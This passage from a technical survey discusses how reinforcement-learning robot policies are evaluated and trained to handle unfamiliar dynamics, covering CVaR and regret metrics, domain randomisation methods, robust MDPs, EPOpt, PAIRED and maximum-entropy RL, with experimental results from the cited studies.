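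A single context in which no policy can succeed also makes the worst case uninformative. If the list includes a robot with a dead motor, every policy has a worst-case return of 0. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) gives a small example in which one policy earns 0 in both of two contexts, and another earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. The first policy ranks higher on worst-case return, by a single point, even though it never achieves anything.

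CVaR equals the average when the fraction is 100% and approaches the worst case as the fraction shrinks. In the delivery example, the cautious policy is best below 30%, the middle policy between 30% and 70%, and the fast policy above 70%. Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms for a sensible measure of risk, including that the risk of running two robots together should not exceed the sum of their separate risks. CVaR, the average and the worst case all satisfy the six axioms, so the axioms do not determine how cautious to be.

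CVaR can show differences between policies that don't appear in the average. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested policies for a simulated robot that finds its way around obstacles. The contexts were maps, but the same test would work for physical parameters such as friction. They sampled 10,000 solvable maps and ran each policy ten times on every map to find its worst maps. They then ran the policy again on those maps and reported only the new success rate. The first runs would understate the success rate, because the worst maps would include some on which the policy was just unlucky. The training methods had similar success rates over all the maps but differed clearly on the worst ones.

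Regret accounts for how hard each context is. A return of 50 is respectable on ice, where the best possible is 65, but poor on concrete. With the dead motor, the best possible return is also 0, so the regret is 0 and the comparison between policies does not change. Chapman and colleagues use this kind of standard when they look for a policy whose return is within ε of the best in every test context.

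Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimising the maximum regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that every return is clearly a success or a failure. The distinction is clear enough if the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either group. A policy that succeeds wherever possible then always has a regret smaller than the gap. A policy that fails in a solvable context has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot have the smallest maximum regret. Maximising the average or worst-case return does not guarantee the same result. In another of their examples, a policy that succeeds in every context averages 75, but five policies that do not always succeed average 80.

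Regret is hard to calculate because the best attainable return is usually unknown. Rutherford and colleagues call the calculation intractable in all but the simplest tasks, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) confirms that practical methods rely on approximations. However, researchers can train a specialist policy for each of a few chosen contexts and use its result as a lower limit on the best attainable. For the two-legged robot with the 15 kg load, the specialist completed 97% of the segments, so the original policy's regret was at least 94 percentage points.

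Some regret may also be unavoidable if the context is hidden. In Biedenkapp's example of two contexts with opposite correct actions, an agent that cannot tell them apart has a maximum regret of at least one half. A point lost on ice also adds as much regret as a point lost on concrete. If a return below 55 meant the robot had injured someone, the middle policy would be unacceptable despite its low regret.

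A pass threshold is best when the task has a natural definition of success. Packer and colleagues count an episode of HalfCheetah or Hopper as a success if the robot walks 20 metres. They argue that success is easier to compare across contexts than return, because a heavier torso uses more energy and so changes the reward, while the 20-metre target stays the same. The threshold also allows comparisons between studies that use different reward functions for the same robot.

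The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 50, the cautious and middle policies pass on every floor. At 55, only the cautious policy does. At 70, the cautious policy passes on no floor, while the other two pass in 80% of cases. At 90, only the fast policy passes on any floor. A threshold also ignores how badly a policy fails. Majumdar and Pavone therefore recommend limits on the probability of failure for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for outcomes that vary in severity. Banking regulators faced a similar problem with value at risk, which is the loss that a bank will exceed only with a given small probability. It does not account for how large the losses beyond that level may be. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced it with CVaR for market risk.

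### The generalisation gap

Many studies also report the generalisation gap, which is the average return in training contexts minus the average return in test contexts. If the three delivery policies had been trained on concrete and carpet and then tested on ice, their gaps would be 100 for the fast policy, 0 for the cautious one and 30 for the middle one.

A policy can have a small gap and still perform badly. A robot that moved its joints at random would fall on every floor, so its gap would be close to 0, like that of the cautious policy. Kirk and colleagues point out this flaw and add that the gap can vanish because the test contexts are easier than the training contexts. A method can even reduce the gap by making the policy worse in training.

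They still see a use for the gap. Benchmark tasks often differ greatly from the eventual job, and someone choosing an algorithm for a new job may care more about how far its performance will drop than about its benchmark score. They recommend test performance as the main measure, using the gap to choose between algorithms whose test results are nearly equal.

Training return alone is not a reliable guide either. Zhao and colleagues compared seven variants of PPO on five simulated tasks and gave each a test score by summing its returns as the physical parameters moved further from their training values. In four of the tasks, variants with higher training returns tended to have lower test scores, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.63. In the fifth, the correlation was 0.32. With only seven variants per task, correlations of this size could be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect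 the best policy in training to be the best in new dynamics.

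## Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for unfamiliar dynamics by varying the context in the simulator. The designer chooses a distribution ν over contexts, and training searches for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[return of π in context c], with c drawn from ν.

This is the average return over contexts the designer chose, rather than those the robot will meet. The designer hopes the real world will behave like another draw from ν.

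### The training loop

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, describe the usual procedure, which runs as follows:

1. Build a simulator of the robot and its surroundings, and calibrate it until it roughly matches the real system.
2. Choose which parameters to vary, and a range for each.
3. At the start of an episode, draw a value for every parameter and keep these values until the episode ends.
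4. Run the policy, update its weights with a reinforcement learning algorithm, and return to step 3.
5. After training, put the policy on the robot with its weights unchanged.

Calibration does not have to be exact, but the ranges must cover the real system. The policy does not receive the context as an input, because nobody could supply it on the real robot. Chen and colleagues point out that the best policy for the objective therefore generally depends on the history.

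### Pushing a puck

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), an early test on a real robot, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an arm with seven joints to push a puck to a random target on a table. They randomised 95 parameters. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from 0.25 to 4 times its default value, and the damping of each joint from 0.2 to 20 times. The puck's mass ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 kg (the real one weighed about 0.2 kg), and its friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5. They also varied the table height, the strength of the arm's position controller and the delay between actions, and added noise to the sensor readings.

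During training, a second network, the critic, predicted the return so that the algorithm could tell good actions from bad ones. Only the critic received the true parameters. This does not harm the transfer, because the robot runs the policy without the critic. Training took about 100 million time steps, or eight hours on 100 processor cores.

The researchers calibrated the simulator very little, and the joints of the real and simulated arms moved in clearly different ways under the same commands. The policies still transferred, but only if they were trained with randomisation.

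| Policy | Randomised training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | No | 51% | 0 of 10 |
| Memoryless | Yes | 83% | 8 of 12 |
| With the last eight states and actions | Yes | 87% | 14 of 20 |
| Recurrent network | Yes | 91% | 25 of 28 |

The two memoryless policies differ only in randomisation, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence that randomisation helps. The recurrent policy did best on the real arm, but with so few trials its lead over the other randomised policies could be chance. It also succeeded in 91% of trials with a packet of crisps attached to the bottom of the puck, which changed the friction. Unlike the floorball shot in Arndt and colleagues' experiment, pushing lets the robot see how the puck responds and correct its mistakes.

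Peng and colleagues then trained recurrent policies, each with one quantity held fixed. The real arm succeeded in 14 of 22 trials after training with the masses of its parts fixed, 13 of 27 with puck friction fixed, 5 of 17 with the delay between actions fixed, and 3 of 12 without sensor noise. Delay and noise seem to have mattered most, although a designer who thought only about the physics of pushing might have left them out.

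### How wide the ranges should be

Randomisation ranges that are too narrow leave a robot unprepared. In a recent example, Dai and colleagues' two-legged robot trained with at most 3 kg of added load and failed in every real trial with 15 kg.

Widening the ranges, the obvious remedy, has two drawbacks. The first is overly cautious behaviour. A policy that cannot tell contexts apart has to compromise between them, and wider ranges give more weight to the extremes. If the designer of the delivery robot in the previous section filled the simulator with ice as a precaution, the robot would walk slowly on concrete. Memory reduces this problem if the policy can identify the floor in time.

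Randomising too widely can also prevent the agent from learning anything. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) trained an arm to push a box with an unknown centre of mass, randomising 17 parameters. They trained ten policies on the full ranges from the start, and none learned any meaningful behaviour. On the real arm, these policies never brought the box within 3 cm of the target in 30 attempts. Policies trained without randomisation did better, succeeding in 4 of 30.

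Randomising more parameters makes learning harder. Suppose an untrained agent can succeed only if every parameter lies in the middle half of its range. With one parameter, half of all uniform draws qualify. With 17, only one in 131,072 does, so the agent almost never receives a reward to learn from.

The shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. Peng and colleagues varied joint damping between 0.2 and 20 times the default and drew its logarithm uniformly, which puts 65% of the draws above the default. Drawing the damping itself uniformly would have put 96% above it.

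### Automatic widening

One way around the problem is to start with a single context and widen the parameter ranges as the agent improves. OpenAI used this method, called automatic domain randomisation, to train a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). Each parameter has a lower and an upper bound, which both start at the calibrated value. In some episodes, the algorithm picks one parameter at random, sets it to one of its bounds and draws the others from their current ranges. Once it has enough results for that bound, it averages the policy's performance. It moves the bound outward by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, and back inward if the average is below a lower threshold.

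The researchers first compared automatic ranges with hand-chosen ones on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to up to 50 target orientations in a row. Both policies trained for about 14 days with the same computing power. In simulation, the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes and the one with automatic ranges 40.5. On the real hand, the averages over ten trials were 2.7 and 13.3. The simulated test used the hand-chosen ranges, so the first policy's high score there mainly reflected how well it had learned its own training contexts.

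Manually chosen ranges can also go out of date. A policy from OpenAI's earlier work on the same block task averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but 4.0 when the researchers reran it after modifying the hand.

For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy had to carry them out with one robot hand. Training varied the cube's size, mass and friction, as well as gravity, delays, play in the motors and observation noise. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. The researchers had calibrated the simulated hand's joints against recordings of the real hand, but made only a rough attempt to match the simulated cube to the real one, so the policy had to handle the real cube's dynamics largely zero-shot.

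A full scramble, which the researchers count as equivalent to solving the cube, took 43 successful manipulations. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand. After two weeks of training, the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8 manipulations and the one with automatic ranges averaged 3.8. Neither got halfway in any trial. The best policy, which had trained for months on more computers, averaged 26.8. It got at least halfway in six trials and completed the scramble in two. This policy used sensors inside the cube to measure how far each face had turned. When the system had to estimate this from camera images, the average fell to 12.8 and no trial completed the scramble.

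The policies with the widest ranges did best, but they had also trained the longest. The cube project used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and the researchers kept changing the simulator and the network, so its results cannot show how much of the improvement came from wider ranges. The block experiment is better evidence because the training time was equal, though it compares only one policy of each kind.

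A further experiment tested whether the gradual widening matters or only the final ranges. The researchers trained new policies from scratch, each with its ranges fixed at those the algorithm had reached at one of four stages. In simulation, the policy trained on gradually widening ranges reached a high score much sooner than any of these, and policies with wider fixed ranges learned more slowly.

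The policy, a recurrent network, adapted within an episode. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average and later flips about 4 seconds. Some of the early delay came from the cube's random starting position. But when the researchers erased the network's memory after the tenth flip, the next flip again took longer, and the time then fell as before. They could also predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy. The accuracy for mass was only 50–60%, barely better than guessing, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

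### Drawing the informative contexts more often

Automatic widening changes the bounds of each range but mostly samples uniformly between them. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps the ranges fixed and changes how often each value is sampled. Its motivating example is a simulated lunar lander whose engine strength varies from 8 to 20. Weaker engines make landing harder, and a policy trained only at the default strength of 13 already succeeds above 12. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the full range than one trained on all of it.

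Usually nobody knows in advance which contexts are hard, so a second learner, the sampler, has to find them. For each context that the sampler proposes, the current policy runs once there and once in a fixed reference context. A classifier, the discriminator, tries to tell the two runs apart. The sampler receives the reward

r = log D(τ),

where D(τ) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to run τ having come from the proposed context. The sampler thus learns to propose contexts in which the policy behaves unusually. The policy trains on these runs until they look more like the reference, and the sampler then moves on. For the lander, the draws were roughly uniform for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines, and finally on weak ones. An adversary would earn its reward from the agent's failures, but this sampler earns it from differences in behaviour.

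The researchers transferred five policies per method to a small real robot arm and varied its motor torque in a reaching task and the puck's friction in a pushing task. Over 125 runs per setting, the policies trained with the learned sampler did at least as well as those trained with uniform draws, and their results varied less.

The method still depends on sensible parameter ranges. When the researchers allowed engine strengths down to 6, the sampler concentrated on values below about 8, where landing is almost impossible, and the policy deteriorated. A context can be unusual because the policy has something to learn there or because no policy could succeed there, and the discriminator does not distinguish between the two. The uneven sampling did reveal the problem before anyone had put the policy on a robot.

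### The widest distribution the agent can handle

DORAEMON, the method that Tiboni, Klink and colleagues propose, sets an explicit limit on how often the agent may fail. It solves

maximise H(ν) subject to P(success) ≥ α, with c drawn from ν.

H(ν) is the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is. For a uniform distribution over a range of width w, the entropy is log w. The designer defines success, for example as moving the box to within 3 cm of the target, and sets the required success rate α.

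The algorithm alternates between training the policy and adjusting ν. To adjust ν, it has to predict how often the policy would succeed under a new distribution. It does this by reweighting the K episodes it has just collected:

estimated success rate = (1/K) Σ σₖ · ν_new(cₖ) / ν_old(cₖ)

Here σₖ is 1 if episode k was a success and 0 otherwise, and cₖ is its context. If the new distribution makes slippery floors twice as likely, each success on such a floor counts double. The algorithm can therefore estimate the new success rate without extra test episodes. The estimate is reliable only if the two distributions are similar, so the algorithm limits how much ν can change at once. If the success rate has fallen below α, the algorithm first looks for a nearby distribution with a higher rate, which often means narrowing the range again.

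One example is a cart that has to balance on a slope using a motor of limited force. Beyond a certain angle, gravity is stronger than the motor and no policy can succeed. The algorithm was not given this angle, and it widened the range of slopes until failures on the impossible ones reached the permitted failure rate. The policies learned to balance on all the feasible slopes.

In their main experiments, the researchers set α to 0.5, so the agent could fail in half of its training episodes. A stricter limit would keep the distribution narrower, so the agent would see fewer difficult contexts. Using a success rate also prevents a few very low returns in impossible contexts from dominating the decision, as they could with an average.

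With DORAEMON, the arm pushed the real box to its target in 18 of 30 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with automatic widening and 14 with LSDR, an earlier method that adjusts the distribution to perform well over a given reference range. The difference between 18 and 14 could easily be chance, but in 10,000 simulated attempts the success rates were 67% for DORAEMON and 38% for LSDR. The real arm would touch the box lightly, which revealed the off-centre weight, and then move its gripper to compensate.

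Tiboni and colleagues attribute the weak result of automatic widening to its inefficient use of data, since each test episode provides information about only one bound of one parameter. OpenAI had enough computing power to use the method despite this inefficiency. DORAEMON's performance declined late in training on two of six simulated benchmark tasks, probably because training had begun to include harder or impossible contexts. The researchers therefore kept the best policy from each run instead of the last.

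### Changing the context during an episode

The methods above usually keep physical parameters such as mass and friction fixed within an episode. In August 2026, Mráz and Biedenkapp tested training in which the context changes while the agent acts, even though it stays fixed in the test. One of their schedules is a sine wave,

cₜ = c₀ + A · sin(ωt),

which moves the context up and down around its starting value c₀. Others drift steadily, jump at random times or follow a random walk.

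They tried this on three simulated tasks, varying the length of a pole the agent had to balance and the position of a load on a two-legged walker and a racing car. When the agent could not see the context, the best schedule raised the score from 410 to 463 for the pole, from 92 to 131 for the walker and from 104 to 592 for the car. When the agent could see the context, the schedules also helped with the pole and the walker, but the car failed with or without them.

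These gains are probably overstated. The researchers compared a static baseline with the best of many schedules, which they chose by its score on the test contexts. The static baseline also drew its contexts from a few fixed values, only three for the walker. A changing context passes through the values in between, so some of the benefit may come from seeing more contexts rather than from seeing them change. A static baseline that drew from the whole continuous range would separate the two explanations.

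The researchers ruled out one explanation, that a changing context leads the agent to visit more states. They divided the states of the pole task into 20,736 cells and found that the agent visited between 6.5% and 6.8% of them under every kind of training. They suggest that changing the context instead keeps the policy from becoming too specialised. They also searched for sequences of schedules, but these did not consistently beat the best single schedule.

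### Fitting the distribution to real data

Offline domain randomisation, one of the borderline cases of zero-shot transfer discussed earlier, uses recordings from the real system to choose ν. The recordings consist of transitions (s, a, s′), and the method looks for the distribution of contexts under which they are most probable. If φ stands for the parameters of that distribution, usually the mean and covariance of a normal distribution, the method maximises the log-likelihood

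L(φ) = Σ log E[T(s′ | s, a, c)], with c drawn from p_φ and the sum over all recorded transitions.

In DROPO, Tiboni and colleagues fit a distribution over contexts to recorded data from the real robot. They put the simulated robot into a recorded state, replay the next λ recorded actions under many sampled contexts, and calculate how probable the real outcome is, given the simulated ones. With λ above 1, small errors in the physics add up and become visible. They then train the policy on the fitted distribution without collecting more real data.

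The expectation is inside the logarithm, so each transition can have its own context. Suppose half the recorded steps fit a friction of 0.4 and the other half a friction of 0.6. A single value of 0.5 may fit neither half well, whereas a distribution spread around 0.5 can make both reasonably probable. The fitted spread can therefore compensate for effects the simulator lacks.

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* proves that, if the simulator can reproduce the real dynamics exactly, the fitted mean converges to the true context and the covariance to zero as the number of transitions increases. In the limit, the method stops randomising and becomes a form of system identification.

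The most important assumption is that some setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces the real system exactly. The recorded transitions must also be independent draws from the same distribution, and the search must cover a bounded set of parameters. Transition probabilities must be bounded and change continuously with the parameters, and every recorded transition must have a probability above some positive minimum under every candidate distribution. The data must also identify the context, so that no other distribution explains them equally well. Under these assumptions, the probability of an error larger than any given size goes to zero. If the log-likelihood also changes at a limited rate with φ, the estimate converges with probability one.

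Identification can easily fail. If a robot never slips in the recordings, many friction values explain them equally well. More data help only if the robot does something that reveals the missing quantity. Errors in such estimates can be large, as when Dai and colleagues overestimated the friction of a slippery floor.

The assumption that the simulator family includes the real system is rarely strictly true. If a real foot bends and the simulated one is rigid, the estimate has no true context to converge to, and the theorem does not apply. Chen and colleagues' bounds for uniform randomisation rely on the same assumption. A policy can still succeed when the assumption is false: in Peng and colleagues' experiment, the arm pushed the puck just as well with a packet of crisps attached, though the simulator did not model the packet.

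### Training with few contexts

Randomisation requires a simulator that can run in many contexts, and building these can be expensive, for example if each one is a different robot body. Chapman and colleagues ask how far an agent can get with data from a single context c₀ and knowledge of how the dynamics change around it. Their starting point is the Bellman equation, which many algorithms use to train the critic:

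Q(s, a, c) = E[R + γ · Q(s′, a′, c)]

Q is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected return from taking the policy's action a′ in the next state s′. For a context c near c₀, the researchers replace the unknown reward and next state with the straight-line estimates described in the previous section. They prove that, under suitable smoothness conditions, a policy that is nearly optimal in this approximate problem is also nearly optimal in the true one. If the approximate Q is always within δ of the true Q, a policy whose return is within ε of the best in the approximate problem is within 2δ + 2ε of the best in the true one.

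For deterministic dynamics, this leads to a simple way of generating extra training data. The agent acts only in c₀ and stores its transitions. For each stored transition, the algorithm draws a small change Δc and shifts the next state and the reward:

s′_new = s′ + (∂s′/∂c) · Δc

r_new = r + (∂R/∂c) · Δc + (∂R/∂s′) · (∂s′/∂c) · Δc

The last term accounts for the shifted state's effect on the reward. The agent then trains on the new transition as if it came from context c₀ + Δc. In the simplest test, the next state is s + a + c, so adding Δc gives exactly the state that a simulator would have produced.

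The researchers compared this with ordinary training in c₀ and with local domain randomisation, which runs the simulator in the nearby contexts themselves. On a pendulum with varying gravity, training on the shifted data and local randomisation both consistently beat ordinary training. For a simulated runner and a four-legged robot, training on the shifted data did about as well as local randomisation in most contexts, though ordinary training was best for the runner at target speeds above 2.6. These two tasks varied the target speed or direction, not the physics, so the evidence for new dynamics comes from small problems such as the pendulum.

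The method also needs more information than a robot usually has. The agent must observe the context, and the simulator must supply the derivatives of the next state and reward. A simulator that supplies these can often run with other parameter values too, and ordinary randomisation then provides exact data instead of approximations. Chapman and colleagues suggest their method may be more useful when there are so many parameters that random draws cover the space poorly, but they have not tested this.

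## Robust objectives

A policy trained by domain randomisation can still fail in rare contexts, because these contexts contribute little to the average return. A robust objective gives more weight to contexts where the policy performs poorly. The oldest form maximises the return under the worst dynamics that the designer considers possible, however unlikely they are.

### The robust Bellman equation

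A robust Markov decision process has an uncertainty set in place of the transition function T. For each state s and action a, the set P(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that might be the true one. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently worked out how to find the policy with the best worst-case return. Both rely on a robust version of the Bellman equation:

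V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)) ]

V(s) is the best return the agent can guarantee from state s. The minimum represents an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, who sees the action and then picks the least favourable distribution in the set.

Suppose that a risky action gives a reward of 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that a safe action always gives 6. The designer estimates the success probability at 0.8, but it could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Under the estimate, the risky action has an expected reward of 8, so the agent chooses it. The robust equation uses the lowest probability, 0.5, which reduces the risky action's expected reward to 5, so the agent chooses the safe action. The safe action is the worse choice on average if the true probability is above 0.6.

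To solve the equation, one starts with any guess for V, substitutes it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as it does without uncertainty. Computing the inner minimum makes each round slower. In Iyengar's tests on random problems with ten actions, the robust calculation took a little under twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states, and almost five times as long with 2,000. The method stores one value per state, so it suits inventories or small grid worlds better than a walking robot, whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously.

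### Rectangularity

The robust equation finds the worst distribution separately for each state and action. The result is a true worst case only if these distributions can occur in any combination. This assumption is called rectangularity because a rectangle allows any horizontal position to be paired with any vertical one.

A context that stays fixed for the whole episode violates rectangularity. An icy floor is icy at every step, but rectangularity allows the floor to be icy in the states where the robot hurries and sticky in the states where it slides. Suppose an agent passes through two states in sequence, in either context X or context Y. Action a earns 10 points in the first state if the context is X, 10 points in the second state if the context is Y, and nothing otherwise. A safe action earns 3 points in either state.

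| | Context X | Context Y | Rectangular worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action a in the first state | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Action a in the second state | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total for always choosing a | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total for always playing safe | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Always choosing action *a* earns 10 in either context, but the robust equation values it at 0 because it lets nature use Y in the first state and X in the second. The agent therefore plays safe and gives up 4 points to guard against a combination that cannot occur.

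Iyengar gives an example of the same problem. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the proportion. Rectangularity allows the proportion to differ between the announcement and the reveal. If the 60 balls are all green at the announcement, the chance that the ball is not green is 1/3. If they are all blue at the reveal, a ball that is not green has a 1/3 chance of being red. The worst-case chance of red is then 1/9, which no single urn could produce.

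The assumption is more reasonable if conditions change between decisions. Iyengar notes that a driver who returns to a junction may find new delays there, whereas a data network sends packets so quickly that the delays may hardly change between packets. A robot on a floor of unknown friction is closer to the second case.

Iyengar also compares a nature that can choose new dynamics on every visit to a state with one that must keep its first choice. For a policy that ignores history, the two give the same worst-case return, and he concludes that the problems with rectangularity disappear for such policies. His conclusion holds only for problems caused by repeated visits to the same state. In the table, the agent visits each state once, and the worst case still drops from 10 to 0 because nature can choose different contexts in different states.

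Without the rectangularity assumption, even the worst-case return of a single given policy can be NP-hard to calculate, as Grand-Clément (2026) proves for general uncertainty sets in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. No known algorithm can therefore calculate it in reasonable time for every large problem. The proof shows that a method for calculating it could also decide whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once, a problem already known to be NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that the repeated calculation depends on the error shrinking steadily, which is not guaranteed in the non-rectangular case.

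Some looser sets, such as r-rectangular ones, keep a Bellman equation even though the transitions out of different states may depend on one another. However, *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that a policy's worst case over an r-rectangular set is the same as over a larger, fully rectangular one. Such sets therefore cannot describe contexts X and Y, where the two worst cases differ (10 and 0).

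### Training on the worst contexts

The mixing stops if nature must keep one context for the whole episode. One way to do this is to treat the context distribution ν as uncertain and choose the policy that maximises average return under the least favourable distribution near ν. This is a form of distributionally robust reinforcement learning, a term that also covers robust MDPs whose uncertainty sets surround an estimated transition distribution.

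CVaR, the average over the worst contexts, fits this description exactly. At a fraction ε, it equals

min over ν′ of E[J(π, c)], with c drawn from ν′ and ν′(c) ≤ ν(c) / ε for every context c.

For the delivery robot, ice has a probability of 0.2. With ε = 0.4, nature can raise this to at most 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. At that probability, the middle policy averages 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 = 65, which is the CVaR found earlier.

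Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, turned this objective into a simple training method for neural networks:

1. Draw 240 contexts from the training distribution and run the current policy for one episode in each.
2. Rank the episodes by return.
3. Keep only the worst fraction ε. With ε at 0.1, these are the 24 episodes with the lowest returns.
4. Update the policy on those episodes and return to step 1.

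With ε at 1, the method keeps every episode and is ordinary domain randomisation. Using a small ε from the start made learning unstable, because the underlying algorithm learns by making successful behaviour more likely, and an untrained policy rarely succeeds in its worst episodes. The researchers therefore kept all the episodes for the first 100 updates and applied the chosen ε for the next 100.

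The experiments used a simulated one-legged hopper with varying torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The policies were memoryless. A return above about 2,500 roughly means that the robot hopped forward for the whole episode without falling.

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average context | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
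| All episodes (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst 10% (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst 5% (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Most of the improvement in the mean came from simply varying the contexts. Training on the worst tenth of episodes then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile, so the robot stayed upright in over 90% of the tests. Training on the worst twentieth instead lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile and barely helped the very worst episodes, perhaps because each update used only 12 episodes.

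In a further test, the torso mass stayed at 6 throughout training while the other three quantities varied. The policy trained on the worst tenth still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass had varied too. Training for bad friction and damping evidently made the policy somewhat robust to other changes. All this evidence is ten years old and comes from simple simulated robots, and it is little guide to the size of the trade-off for a modern policy with memory.

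With ε at 0.1, EPOpt discards 216 of every 240 episodes it runs. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this waste by predicting which contexts will be hard. A small generative network learns from earlier results how the loss depends on quantities such as the robot's mass. Before each update, the network scores a large pool of candidate contexts, and the algorithm runs the policy only in those with the highest scores. Each score combines the predicted loss with the network's uncertainty about it, so the algorithm also tries contexts whose loss is still uncertain.

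The predictions are always slightly out of date, because the policy has changed since the results were collected. Wang and colleagues prove that a small enough update probably preserves the ranking of the contexts, and the selection depends only on that ranking. Their method approximates CVaR with some bias. In tests that included domain randomisation for robots, it was more robust than earlier methods on hard and out-of-range tasks and needed fewer interactions with the simulator.

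In both methods, impossible contexts can fill the worst tenth and displace contexts the policy could learn from.

### Minimax regret through environment design

Dennis and colleagues avoid impossible contexts by training against regret, the gap between the best attainable return and the policy's own. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains a second agent to estimate the best attainable return. The main agent is the protagonist and the second is the antagonist. A third learner, the adversary, chooses the contexts. One round of training goes as follows:

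1. The adversary proposes a context.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each run several episodes in it.
3. The algorithm estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

An adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failures does best by making the task impossible, and the protagonist then learns nothing. In PAIRED, the adversary gets no reward for an impossible context because the antagonist fails there too. If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary gets the most reward for the easiest context that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. The contexts therefore tend to become harder as the protagonist improves.

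Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three learners reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly respond as well as possible, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible maximum regret. They cannot guarantee that training reaches such an equilibrium.

The PAIRED experiment with changed dynamics used a simulated hopper. During training, the adversary applied extra forces to the joints, and the limit on these forces rose over the first 300 updates from a tenth of the agent's own strength to its full strength. A pure worst-case adversary then drove the return to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable, and its protagonist did better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction. The comparison is somewhat unfair to worst-case training, which can work with a carefully chosen limit, but PAIRED did not need that tuning.

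The larger differences appeared in mazes, where the adversary placed the walls. In a human-designed labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of 50 trials, those trained against a worst-case adversary in 10%, and those trained on random layouts in none. In a second difficult maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Random block placement almost never produces long corridors, so the adversary's ability to build them mattered a great deal. Friction and mass are single numbers that random draws cover easily, so PAIRED may not have a similar advantage in new dynamics.

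The accuracy of the regret estimate also depends on how well the antagonist performs. If neither agent has learned to walk on ice, their returns there are equally poor, so the estimated regret is near zero and the adversary gets little reward for proposing ice, even though a good policy exists.

### Robustness from random actions

Some robustness comes without an adversary or an uncertainty set. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the basis of the widely used algorithm SAC, rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. It maximises

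J_ent(π; T, r) = E[ Σ ( r(s, a) + α · H(π(· | s)) ) ],

where H(π(· | s)) is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in state s, and α sets how much variety is worth. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, illustrate the effect with a robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. An ordinary policy always took the same route and nearly always hit a barrier that the researchers added after training. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, and some of them went around the barrier.

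They also prove a guarantee for episodes of N steps with positive rewards, with α set to 1:

min over T′ of J_ent(π; T′, r) ≥ N · exp( J_ent(π; T, r̄) ), where r̄ = (1/N) · log r + H(s′ | s, a).

The minimum covers all dynamics T′ within a certain distance of the training dynamics T, so training on r̄ raises a lower bound on the worst-case value for r. The logarithm makes r̄ pessimistic, because a drop in reward from 1 to 0.1 counts as much as a drop from 10 to 1. The last term of r̄ is the randomness of the next state, which is difficult to estimate, but the designer can ignore it if it is the same everywhere.

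An agent trained on reward r is provably robust only for a different reward, so the guarantee is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. The guaranteed lower bound may also be far below the true worst-case return. The permitted dynamics depend on the policy, and Eysenbach and Levine leave open how they relate to the uncertainty sets in other robust methods. The theory predicts that the set of permitted dynamics grows with the policy's entropy, so a larger entropy coefficient α should make the policy more robust.

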